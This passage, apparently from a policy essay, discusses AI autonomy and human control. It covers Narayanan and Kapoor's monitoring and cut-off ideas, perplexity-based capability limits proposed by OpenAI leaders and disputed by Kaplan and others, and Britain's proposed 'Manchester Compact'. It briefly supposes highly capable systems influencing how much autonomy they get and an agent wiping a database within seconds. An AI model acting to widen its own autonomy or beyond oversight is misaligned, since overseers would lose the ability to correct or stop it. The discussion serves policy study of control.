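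In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability does not lead directly to danger. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify the environment. A system gains power when people give it access and authority, and people can withhold both while its capability grows. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe forms of control other than approving every action, including auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a system no more access than its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

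Narayanan and Kapoor are the most optimistic of these writers about keeping autonomy low. Gwern expects competition to remove supervision, whereas they expect poorly controlled AI to be too unreliable to make business sense. Both views can be right about different businesses. ExxonMobil bears the losses from its own mistakes, and it keeps its well adviser at a lower autonomy level than its own rules would allow. A company whose agents' mistakes mainly harm other people has less reason to limit autonomy, unless the law makes it liable. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on people remaining able to withhold power from the system, which becomes doubtful if very capable systems influence how much autonomy they have.

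### Limits on capability and demands for control

By late 2026, some of the companies building the most capable models were proposing to limit capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers could share. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th piece of a text before seeing it, its perplexity over $n$ pieces is

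$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. Pachocki argues that progress at prediction is the thing to track, because most modern AI techniques use the intelligence a model gains from being trained to predict a very large body of data.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a policy based on this in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. As Constantin describes the plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman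 and Brockman don't specify where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had earlier explained why such rules are hard to enforce. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work, because superintelligence was getting cheaper to build and the number of developers was rising. A limit on capability would be hard to enforce for much the same reasons if it had to apply to every developer.

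Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called perplexity, or the equivalent "pretraining loss", an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Kaplan argues that the measure therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

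OpenAI's perplexity figures illustrate the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after the prediction stage. The comparison may be imprecise, because scores also depend on how a model divides text into pieces. In the same period, OpenAI went from selling a chatbot to selling agents that edit code and operate a browser. A perplexity limit would have blocked all of this progress if set just below GPT-4's level of prediction, and allowed nearly all of it if set just above. Perplexity barely reflects the growth of autonomous capacity, the part of capability that matters most to someone worried about agents.

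In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On those figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or to a world in which a cap had pushed every developer to focus on later stages of training.

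The disagreement over perplexity also puts Gwern's claim about intelligence back in question. If Pachocki is right that intelligence comes mostly from prediction, a system can become very capable without acting, which supports the case for a Scientist AI. However, the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that much of the useful ability comes from training on tasks, which is closer to Gwern's view. OpenAI's prediction scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, so neither prediction nor task training has stopped producing progress.

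A capability limit rests on the assumption that autonomy can't be held down reliably once models are strong enough, at least until people can monitor them. Below the limit, a company could still let any model run unattended. Anthropic's other measure instead limits what a model may be used for, without changing its capability. Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A company can apply this kind of limit without agreement on how to measure intelligence, but competitors can't easily check whether it is keeping its promise.

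*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. The plan's first priority is human control, meaning that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Under the plan, developers should also be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham's main worry is that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which concerns autonomy as much as capability.

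None of this requires a low autonomy level. An agent that works alone for a week while someone watches its log and can switch it off might satisfy the demand that people be able to step in, even though it would be at the top of the user-role scale. Because a company's database can disappear in nine seconds, the Compact would need to specify how soon a person must be able to notice a problem and how much the agent can do before then.

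Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control has no exception for systems too capable to control. It can hold only if methods of control keep up with capability, or if developers stop when those methods fall behind. The first is uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Until there is such proof, a government committed to the principle would also need a way to stop developers from building systems it can't control, and would face the same problems of measurement and enforcement as Altman and Brockman.
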